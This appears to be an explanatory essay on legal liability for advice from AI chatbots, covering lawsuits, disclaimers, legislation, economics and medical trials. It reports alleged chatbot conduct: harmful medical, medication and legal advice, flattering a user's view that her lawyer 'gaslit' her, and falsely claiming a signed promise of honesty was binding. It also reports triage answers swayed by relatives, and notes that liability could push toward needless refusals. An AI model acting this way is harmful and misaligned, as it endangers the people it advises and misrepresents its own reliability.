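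Still, the decision didn't test an AI disclaimer. The tribunal discussed no warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it didn't have to decide whether one would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it didn't produce the relevant part, and the tribunal wouldn't accept the airline's own account of them. An exclusion clause might have helped the airline if it had shown the clause to the tribunal.

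The error was also easy to judge, because an airline knows its own refund policy and can check whether its chatbot states it correctly. It is much harder to say what a careful assistant should tell a man about dizziness. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada, but its reasoning about who is responsible for a company's website is simple enough for them to adopt.

### A product, in part

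The product ruling that Rinkerman describes came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

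Her distinction would help the dizzy man, whose best complaint is that the program failed to ask him a question, not that it told him something false. But he would need a court to extend a ruling about a companion app to a program that gives health information, and another court could disagree.

Character.AI told users that everything its characters said was made up. Judge Conway's product ruling didn't depend on that notice. A jury might have had to decide whether it was an adequate warning for a 14-year-old, but ArentFox Schiff notes that Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026. A settlement doesn't decide liability, so the notice's legal effect remained undecided.

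### The referral that disappeared

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, is much closer to the user this dispute is about. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed by Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that represents him, alleges that ChatGPT gave him medical advice for months and that following it nearly killed him.

In October 2024 he asked why the top of his thigh kept going numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test result. ChatGPT interpreted it without telling him to see a doctor, asked whether the result was his own, and offered to help develop a treatment plan. According to the complaint, his conversations contained fewer disclaimers as they grew longer.

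By the summer of 2025 he was having dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner and to treat the condition as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the emergency, it allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was very likely minor. On 13 July, clots in both lungs blocked the blood supply. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

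If these allegations are true, the early referral may have made the later advice more dangerous than it would have been from an assistant that never referred anyone. A man whose assistant tells him to see a doctor about a numb thigh will reasonably assume that it would do the same for something worse. When it then tells him to rest at home, the lack of a referral reassures him that the problem isn't serious.

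OpenAI could argue that another sentence telling Winters to see a doctor might not have changed his mind. He had already seen several doctors, who he felt had dismissed his symptoms, and his family had urged him to get medical care. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT failed to direct him to urgent care "in many instances", so it may have done so in others. The full conversations would be much better evidence than either side's description, because they would show how often ChatGPT referred him to care and in what context.

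OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the press that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* also reports that the company's terms require users to accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk" and to agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI's lawyers may put its defence differently than Pusateri did.

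James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that disclaimers can work in law, "but at some point they give out", because what the chatbot says and does contradicts them. Winters's allegations fit this conduct argument well, since a recovery plan and a numerical threshold for worrying are hard to reconcile with a term against relying on either.

The Winters case has joined a group of ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law reports that the courts began coordinating similar cases there in February 2026. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, so a ruling on OpenAI's terms could affect many other lawsuits.

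### Good advice and bad advice in the same conversation

Other plaintiffs describe different mixes of warnings and advice. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state with a history of depression and bipolar behaviour, alleges that ChatGPT advised him on medicines and doses before and after he spent several weeks in hospital in 2025. When he said he wouldn't take a mood stabiliser his doctor had prescribed, it allegedly told him he had every right to stop and offered to help him come off it. His complaint, reported in October 2026, acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

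That concession could help OpenAI because it shows that Rosenthal received some good advice and could have followed it. But the same source also gave him instructions for doing the opposite, and people in that position tend to remember the answer they wanted. A pharmacist who told a patient to obey his doctor and then explained how to stop the doctor's medicine wouldn't get much credit for the first piece of advice.

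Rosenthal's lawyers also complain that ChatGPT kept him talking when it could have said it wasn't qualified and told him to talk to his doctor. They therefore treat the absence of a disclaimer as part of the defect. This argument is slightly awkward, since it suggests that a disclaimer would have made a difference. But they ask for more than a disclaimer, arguing that a reasonable product would have declined to answer his questions about medication and sent him to a professional.

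Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, was in a dispute with the company that managed his rented house, which wanted him to give up one of his two dogs. He alleges that ChatGPT assured him that Danish law let him withhold the rent and that eviction was legally impossible, then drafted the letter telling his landlord he would stop paying. He lost the house in June 2026 after three months without paying rent, according to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, a Greek news report. Sada El-Balad's *استشارة قانونية خاطئة من ChatGPT*, an Egyptian news report, states that he sued in San Francisco on 2 November and that ChatGPT allegedly didn't advise him to get a lawyer.

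If ChatGPT really told Elmfelt that eviction was impossible, it plainly contradicted any general warning about mistakes. "AI can make mistakes" leaves a user to judge how likely a mistake is, while a claim of legal impossibility implies that there is no doubt. But the same complaint describes at least 641 hours of conversation, in which ChatGPT allegedly also persuaded him that they were developing business ventures worth billions. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable person would still have relied on ChatGPT by then, and Elmfelt's lawyers could answer that the company should have noticed a user losing touch with reality. A court might decide the case on either argument without saying much about an ordinary tenant who asks one question about rent.

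The saver is more like the owner of a bridal design business who filed *Craddock v. OpenAI* in the federal court for Northern California in July 2026. She paid for a premium subscription and alleges commercial losses rather than an injury. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes her claim that ChatGPT drafted inadequate confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She argues that OpenAI failed to warn customers that its advice was unreliable.

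After questioning ChatGPT's truthfulness, the plaintiff asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth. She alleges that it supplied an electronic signature and claimed that this was legally binding, and she wants the court to hold OpenAI to that promise. The claim looks weak, because a person who asks for a signed promise of honesty at least suspects that she isn't being told the truth. Still, a chatbot's guarantee of its own truthfulness undermines the company's warning as much as any statement could. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in the report, expects courts to ask whether there was a blanket warning or a statement such as "I am not a doctor", and whether it was enough.

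### When the person harmed never saw the disclaimer

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer says it was harmed because someone else took ChatGPT's advice. Nippon settled Graciela Dela Torre's disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening the case. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. According to the allegations recounted in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), ChatGPT responded that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case.

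A judge denied the motion in February 2025, but the filings continued in a second lawsuit. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that Nippon attributes at least 44 of them to ChatGPT's help, while Kalish gives the total as more than 60, plus a subpoena. One of the filings cited a case that doesn't exist.

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. It accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

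OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. One of its arguments was that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). But Nippon, the insurer, never made that agreement and received no warning. Dela Torre could accept a risk to her own case, but she couldn't agree on Nippon's behalf that it would bear its legal bills.

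The terms might still help OpenAI indirectly. To prove interference with a contract, Nippon has to show that OpenAI meant to cause the breach, and terms that tell people not to use the product as a lawyer are some evidence that it didn't. According to Kalish, Nippon replies that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model. That argument seems weak, since training a model to be helpful is very different from wanting one particular settlement to collapse.

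OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill and "is not a 'person,' but a tool", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports. In the same filing, the company praised it as a research aid that "advances access to justice". Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to benefit from both claims even though they conflict. They are compatible up to a point, because a book of legal forms also helps people without having any legal skill, although it doesn't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

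Nippon tries to use OpenAI's October 2025 ban on tailored advice that requires a licence as evidence against the company. According to the National Law Review commentary, Nippon's complaint treats the change as proof that OpenAI had recognised the danger and chosen to address it through a contract term instead of a safer design. OpenAI has denied that the ban was new. American evidence rules may also limit Nippon's argument. They generally stop plaintiffs from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix things, although plaintiffs can sometimes use it for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed fix was feasible.

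The court may never need to rule on the disclaimer. An older Illinois statute bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and a 1917 statute bars corporations from doing so. Kalish considers the 1917 statute the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the older one, which makes OpenAI's argument about not being a "person" stronger than it might otherwise have been. The case was still pending when he wrote on 9 October 2026.

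### Whether the terms can block a claim

Winters and Dela Torre presumably accepted OpenAI's terms when they signed up. OpenAI cited those terms in court in November 2025, in response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Its defence relied partly on the "sole risk" clause and on Raine's alleged breaches of its rules.

OpenAI's American terms choose California law, which limits what such a clause can do. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, which the court applied in *Tunkl*, makes it against public policy for a contract to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury, or for a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". In 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that businesses in general can't use a contract to cap their damages for wilful harm either.

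A California court will, however, often enforce a clause that excludes liability for ordinary carelessness, unless the service affects the public interest as the hospital's did. This helps explain why plaintiffs such as Winters and Rosenthal accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence as well as of carelessness. If a court agreed that OpenAI had broken the licensing law, the terms would protect the company much less against that claim. The court would first have to accept that a program can practise medicine, or that its maker does so through it, and then that the breach caused the injury.

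An exclusion clause binds only people who agreed to it, so it is a weak defense against a claim by an outsider like Nippon. The terms also send most American users' disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of accepting them. Some claims over bad advice may therefore end without a public ruling on whether the disclaimer worked.

The decided and pending cases compare as follows. The descriptions of conduct in the last five rows are allegations.

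| Case | Disclaimer | Conduct | Latest stage described | Decision on the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Warnings in the terms and in the chat | Invented an accusation against a third party | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | It counted as a reason to doubt the output and as evidence of care |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A link to the correct policy | Misstated the refund policy | Judgment for the passenger, February 2024 | The link did not excuse the airline |
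| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A notice that characters' words are made up | Allegedly made a 14-year-old dependent | Product claims allowed, May 2025, then a reported settlement | The product ruling did not turn on it |
| Winters v. OpenAI | Early referrals that became rarer, and the terms | Diagnosed him and told him to rest | Complaint, July 2026, later joined with similar cases | Not reached at that stage |
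| Rosenthal's claim against OpenAI | Occasional advice to follow his doctor's orders | Advised on doses and on stopping a medicine | Complaint, reported October 2026 | Not reached at that stage |
| Elmfelt's claim against OpenAI | No referral to a lawyer, he alleges | Told him eviction was impossible | Complaint, November 2026 | Not reached at that stage |
| Craddock v. OpenAI | Inadequate warnings, she alleges | Drafted poor contracts and "signed" a promise | Complaint, July 2026 | Not reached at that stage |
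| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | Terms that the user accepted and Nippon did not | Drafted filings that broke a settlement | Motion to dismiss pending, October 2026 | Not reached at that stage |

### New York's bill and California's statute

Legislatures can settle by statute what effect a disclaimer has, which judges would otherwise decide case by case. Texas favoured disclaimers when it exempted software from its ban on unlicensed legal practice if the software carries a conspicuous one. A bill in New York would settle the question against disclaimers.

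When Nippon sued in March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a measure to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, an article on Legal.io. The measure appears to be Senate bill S7263. Commentators say the bill would make a chatbot's owner liable for letting it give substantive advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, and that the owner couldn't avoid liability merely by telling users they are talking to a machine.

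The word "merely" would matter a good deal if the bill became law in that form. A user who reads "You are talking to an AI" learns nothing about how good its legal advice is, so it's sensible to give that sentence little weight. A company could argue that a fuller notice deserves more, for example one explaining that no lawyer has checked the answer and that a missed deadline could lose the case. The courts would have to decide whether the bill let a company rely on such a notice. The bill is also aimed at professions such as medicine and law, so it probably wouldn't cover the saver.

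California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It forbids AI developers and deployers from using terms, in a system's advertising or operation, that imply its health advice comes from a licensed human professional. If a chatbot calls itself "Dr. Lee", small print admitting that it is software is unlikely to make it comply.

Pennsylvania has accused Character.AI of something similar under its own medical licensing law. According to ArentFox Schiff, the state alleges that one of the app's characters made up a licence number. A general notice about fiction doesn't prepare a worried person for this, because a licence number is what she might look for if she were being careful.

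AB 489 would do less about an assistant that diagnoses people without pretending to be human. A company whose assistant says "I'm an AI, not a doctor" probably complies with the statute, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Plaintiffs are trying to use the new law anyway. Watwe's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in May 2026 after their son's death and which includes a claim that seems to rest on this provision. Winters also relies on California's new AI health rules, but his embolism happened in July 2025, about six months before AB 489 took effect. He would need to explain how OpenAI broke a rule that wasn't yet in force.

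### The European directive

The European Union has acted most directly against exclusion clauses. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Under Article 15, a company can't use a contract to limit or exclude that liability towards an injured person. A "sole risk" clause would therefore not defeat a valid claim under the directive.

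Warnings carry slightly more legal weight. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the company presented it, including any instructions. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the American position in comment l. A disclaimer could still reduce what a company pays, because the directive lets courts lower compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. A man who ignored a clear instruction to go to hospital might receive less compensation than one who had seen only "I am not a doctor".

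An injured user would first have to overcome another recital, under which information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A company could argue that an assistant's answer is information too, like the horseradish recipe in the Austrian newspaper. The user could reply that his complaint is about the software that produced the answer, such as its failure to ask about danger signs. The user's argument seems stronger, since otherwise a company could avoid liability for almost any program that communicates in words. But the Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question.

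A model that was on the market before the directive's starting date stays under the old rules, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Because developers revise their assistants constantly, lawyers may argue about whether a particular update changed an assistant enough to make it a new product.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses the data privately. If the dizzy man lived in Europe and used an assistant released in 2027, he could claim for his injury whatever the terms said. A saver in Europe who lost 24,000 euros on a sector fund could not claim under the directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. Its ban on exclusion clauses would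 not help her, so she would have to rely on contract law, negligence or the rules on investment advice, where the disclaimer could still count against her.

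## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and what liability would cost

Users often miss or misunderstand disclaimers, but that doesn't settle who should pay when the advice goes wrong. Once the saver has lost 24,000 dollars, a court can only move the loss to someone else, and the lawsuit adds costs of its own. Some lawyers and economists therefore look for the rule that would reduce such losses in the future at a reasonable cost.

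### Calabresi's test and Hand's formula

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this approach its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought the law should reduce the total of what accidents cost and what people spend on avoiding them. It can't aim to prevent every accident, since hardly anyone would want to ban cars to end road deaths. Reducing the total usually means putting the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the person who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If a hotel guest falls on a dark staircase, that is the hotel, because changing a light bulb is easier than travelling with a torch.

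An older test comes from Learned Hand, a federal judge who had to decide in 1947 whether the owner of a sunken barge had been careless. Other companies' workers had let the barge drift loose in New York Harbor, and the owner's attendant, who might have saved it, was ashore. Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution when its cost, *B*, is lower than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

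*B* < *P* × *L*

He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in such a busy harbour, and that it had to bear part of the loss. Hand was therefore judging a victim's care, so a court could apply his formula to the saver as well as to the brokerage. Both sides may fail it, or both may pass. Under Calabresi's test, a court compares the two sides and can put the loss on one of them even if nobody was careless.

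### The saver's case in invented numbers

Every figure in this calculation is invented. Suppose one in 2,000 conversations like the saver's ends in an avoidable loss of $24,000. The expected loss is then $12 per conversation.

The brokerage could stop its assistant from naming products until it has asked about debts, other savings and when the customer will need the money. Suppose this costs 50 cents a conversation and prevents 80 percent of the losses. The customer could instead pay a human adviser 1,500 dollars, who would prevent all of them. Or she could look up what the fund holds for free, using a minute of her time, worth 50 cents if she values it at 30 dollars an hour. Assume this check catches 30 percent of the bad recommendations.

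| Precaution | Cost per conversation | Loss prevented per conversation | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design change | $0.50 | $9.60 | Losses rarer than one in 38,400 conversations |
| Human adviser | $1,500 | $12 | Losses more common than one in 16 conversations |
| User's own check | No money, or $0.50 of her time | $3.60 | A check that catches fewer than one in 24 bad recommendations |

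Hiring a professional adviser is far too expensive a way to prevent this loss. If all 2,000 customers followed the instruction to "consult a professional", they would spend $3 million to avoid one loss of $24,000. An adviser may help them in other ways, but a company can't call the referral a cheap precaution just because it costs the company nothing.

The design change and the user's check both pass Hand's test, but the design change applies to every conversation, while the check protects only users who think to make it. If one user in ten does, the checks prevent 3 percent of the losses, or 36 cents per conversation. There would be a good case for leaving the loss with users if they all made the check and it caught every bad recommendation, because they would then be the cheapest cost avoiders.

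The 50-cent figure is the most open to challenge. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of AI support for clinicians in which the model cost an average of 4 cents per patient to run. A few extra questions would therefore probably add little to computing costs, though the 4 cents doesn't include paying staff to design and test them.

The brokerage might object that the main cost is lost sales. If one conversation in 100 leads to a fund purchase that earns it 800 dollars, a change that ended those sales would cost it another 8 dollars a conversation. But customers would keep much of that 8 dollars, so that part isn't a cost to society as a whole. The brokerage still might not make the change voluntarily, because without liability it would give up 8.50 dollars a conversation to prevent losses that fall on other people.

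### Facts that only the user knows

Suppose the saver works in the industry the fund invests in. If the industry does badly, she could lose her job and her savings together. The brokerage may not know where she works, but it knows that this matters and can ask her. She seems able to prevent the harm more easily because she already knows where she works, but she may not realise that it matters.

So it often makes sense to expect the company to ask and the user to answer honestly. If the assistant asks about her job and she lies, the brokerage has no cheap way left to prevent the harm, and she should bear most of the loss. The same goes for a customer who hides a debt out of embarrassment.

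People often leave out important facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, read 30 conversations in which people consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot had asked. One participant deliberately withheld facts to test the chatbot's suggestions. That participant is much easier to blame for a bad answer than someone who didn't know that a symptom was important.

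### Developer or deployer

The brokerage can also control which fund its assistant recommends. In an online experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two providers of virtual funds that tracked the same index. The providers charged different fees, and for any given investment one was certain to leave the investor with more money. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one provider, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people who chose the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the other.

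Participants could have found the better provider with a little arithmetic. In an invented example, one provider charges 1 dollar per purchase and 4 percent at the end, and the other charges 2 dollars and 2 percent. Someone investing 100 dollars at a time would pay roughly 5 percent to the first and 4 percent to the second. Many people either didn't do this easy check or let the chatbot talk them out of the result. Telling them that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice made no significant difference.

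The experiment shows how much a deployer's instructions can matter, but not how often real brokerages tell a chatbot to push a particular fund, because the funds were virtual and the researchers chose which one to push. Changing such instructions would cost a brokerage very little apart from the lost sales.

The developer is better placed to fix faults that appear in every deployer's product, such as a model that gives in when users argue with it. Which company is liable matters less than whether the loss falls on the companies or the user, because the companies can bargain with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs are low enough, the parties can reach an efficient arrangement wherever the law initially places liability. A brokerage and a developer can agree on who tests what and who pays, but a saver can't negotiate with either of them.

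### People with no affordable alternative

The best argument against liability is that it could take the assistant away from people who have no better source of advice. Someone with $3,000 in savings can't realistically pay an adviser $1,500. The Star's *Feeling ‘amateur’ at retirement planning, they asked AI for help* (2026) quotes one such user, Yingling: "I don't know anything about investing; I'm very amateur." She credits AI with giving her the confidence to look into her options.

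In Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), a report on the Winters lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri warns that blaming chatbots for people's medical outcomes "risks getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools". OpenAI has said that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. But Pusateri also said that ChatGPT should never be a substitute for medical care. His two statements are hard to reconcile for a patient who can't get an appointment, because the assistant is most valuable to her if it can replace some of that care.

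Some evidence suggests that people would benefit from following AI financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice, then simulated what would happen over a lifetime if people followed the recommendations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Nearly all the simulated savers built up more than $10,000 by age 30. Nearly all invested in shares, mainly through diversified funds, and held a smaller proportion in shares as they aged past 45. The main results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

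The saver's assistant recommended a single industry, so a general-purpose model might have given her better advice than her own brokerage did. But in the simulation, GPT-5.2's advice led people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. A more detailed request written by the researchers reduced this problem, which is another reason to make assistants ask for missing facts.

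All of this depends on people following the advice, and the simulation doesn't show that they would. The Star-Telegram reports a study in which workers who consulted AI tools were 75 percent more likely to save for retirement than those who sought no advice. That is weak evidence that the tools caused the saving, since people who already plan to save are more likely to look for help. The study also grouped chatbots with robo-advisers.

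### Whether people decide better with an assistant

A medical trial tested this more directly, with less encouraging results. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, researchers gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and they chose the right course of action less than half the time. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

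The chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. In one scenario, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

This is a problem for the access argument, because people who can't see a doctor can usually still search the web. The fair comparison is therefore with a free website, and these chatbots did no better. However, the participants were reading about invented patients. Someone frightened about her own headache might describe it more fully or less clearly.

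The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and later models are much more capable. But better medical knowledge may not be enough, because the weak point in the trial was the conversation between chatbot and user.

Most tests of newer products do not include users. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker missed one. Five emergencies are far too few to show that the models are safer. The larger Mount Sinai evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, covered 960 responses to written cases. The product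 underestimated many emergencies. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, when the case mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

A trial listed on Syfrah compares members of the public using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine, and could show whether the Oxford result extends to another model. There is also little research on what people do after consulting a chatbot. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that studies comparing trust in chatbots and doctors relied largely on what people intended to do.

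### Liability for carelessness only

Liability could drive an assistant off the market even if it helps most people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each conversation about savings benefits the customer by 40 dollars on average, before subtracting the 12-dollar expected loss, and earns the brokerage 1 dollar. Even without any design change, the customer comes out 28 dollars ahead on average, so a rule that made the brokerage withdraw the assistant would leave customers worse off on average.

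The effect on access depends on what the brokerage has to pay for. If it is liable only when it has been careless, it can make the 50-cent change, keep half of its dollar and stay in business. If it must also pay for the bad recommendations that remain, it owes another 2.40 dollars a conversation, so it has to charge for the assistant or close it. Many customers would pay a few dollars for something worth 40, but the poorest might not.

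A rule that made the brokerage pay for every loss would be far worse. If one conversation in 100 is followed by a $24,000 loss that no careful adviser could have predicted, the brokerage would owe an average of $240 per conversation for bad luck alone, and no brokerage would offer a free assistant on those terms.

People who favour liability can therefore accept the access argument and still want the brokerage to pay the saver. They can tie liability to careless design, such as letting an assistant recommend a fund after asking only two questions, and leave customers to bear ordinary market losses. A developer that took reasonable care wouldn't owe anything just because its model gave a wrong answer.

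This reply is good, but it assumes that courts can recognise careful design. A company that can't predict what a judge will accept may refuse difficult questions. Refusing is legally safer than answering, because a man who gets no answer about his dizziness can rarely sue, even if a useful answer would have sent him to hospital. Companies may also send too many people to doctors. Bean and colleagues looked for this and found no significant sign that chatbot users judged their cases to be more urgent, but more lawsuits could lead companies to make newer models more cautious.

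Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate customers. If the two sides spent 20,000 dollars arguing over each 24,000-dollar loss, they would add 10 dollars to the cost of an average conversation. The design change would reduce this added cost to 2 dollars by preventing most disputes. A clear rule that led companies to make such changes early would be better than one customers had to enforce case by case.

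### Protection in exchange for disclosure

One way to provide that clarity is to protect companies that meet set conditions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a U.S. Senate bill to do this, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would protect developers from civil liability for their products' errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or financial adviser, uses the product to serve a client.

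To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model specification and a *model card*, a technical document describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The bill defines the specification broadly enough to include system prompts and the guidance for people whose ratings help train the model. The developer could leave out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits and failures.

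The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose the protection for that product. These requirements are much more demanding than a disclaimer that "AI can make mistakes", because a developer that knew its model often missed internal bleeding would have to tell doctors so.

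Lummis's office explained in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their duty to verify what the system produces. That fits Calabresi's test fairly well, since a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can often check its answer cheaply. The patient can also still hold someone responsible.

The bill wouldn't affect the saver, because it doesn't cover people who consult an assistant directly. Extending it to them without other changes would be a mistake, because a model card wouldn't help her judge the sector fund and no professional would check the advice before she acted on it. A version for consumers could require companies to test their assistants on ordinary people before release, as Bean and colleagues recommend for healthcare, and to fix the faults they find. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)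 Bill Overview* lists the RISE Act as still in committee, although the bill's text gave an effective date of 1 December 2025.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can make liability easier to bear by turning a rare, large payment into a regular premium. Lord Griffiths considered this in the surveyors' case, where the professional could insure more easily than the home buyer. It is becoming less certain that AI providers can insure more easily than the people their assistants advise.

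Older business policies may cover AI losses simply because they don't mention them, which insurers call *silent* cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The definition, given in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which includes chatbots. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest of the three exclusions removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) arising out of generative AI.

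A company with that exclusion might have to compensate the man with the bleeding stomach from its own funds. General liability insurance doesn't normally cover a customer's bad investment even without such an exclusion, so the saver's brokerage would rely on *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. The law firm Fenwick notes that the technology version of this insurance could cover software errors. Jones Day (2026) adds that directors' and cyber policies may cover investigations into companies that overstate what their AI can do. But in 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, that is broad enough to exclude most claims like the saver's.

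It isn't clear how many companies have lost cover. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. But in July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes and an executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal they didn't yet know how widely insurers would use them.

The lawyer, Alana McMullin, thinks some insurers may cover the risk for an extra premium instead of excluding it. An insurer could then charge the brokerage less if its assistant asked about debts and other savings before recommending a fund. That would give the brokerage a reason to make the 50-cent change before any customer lost money.
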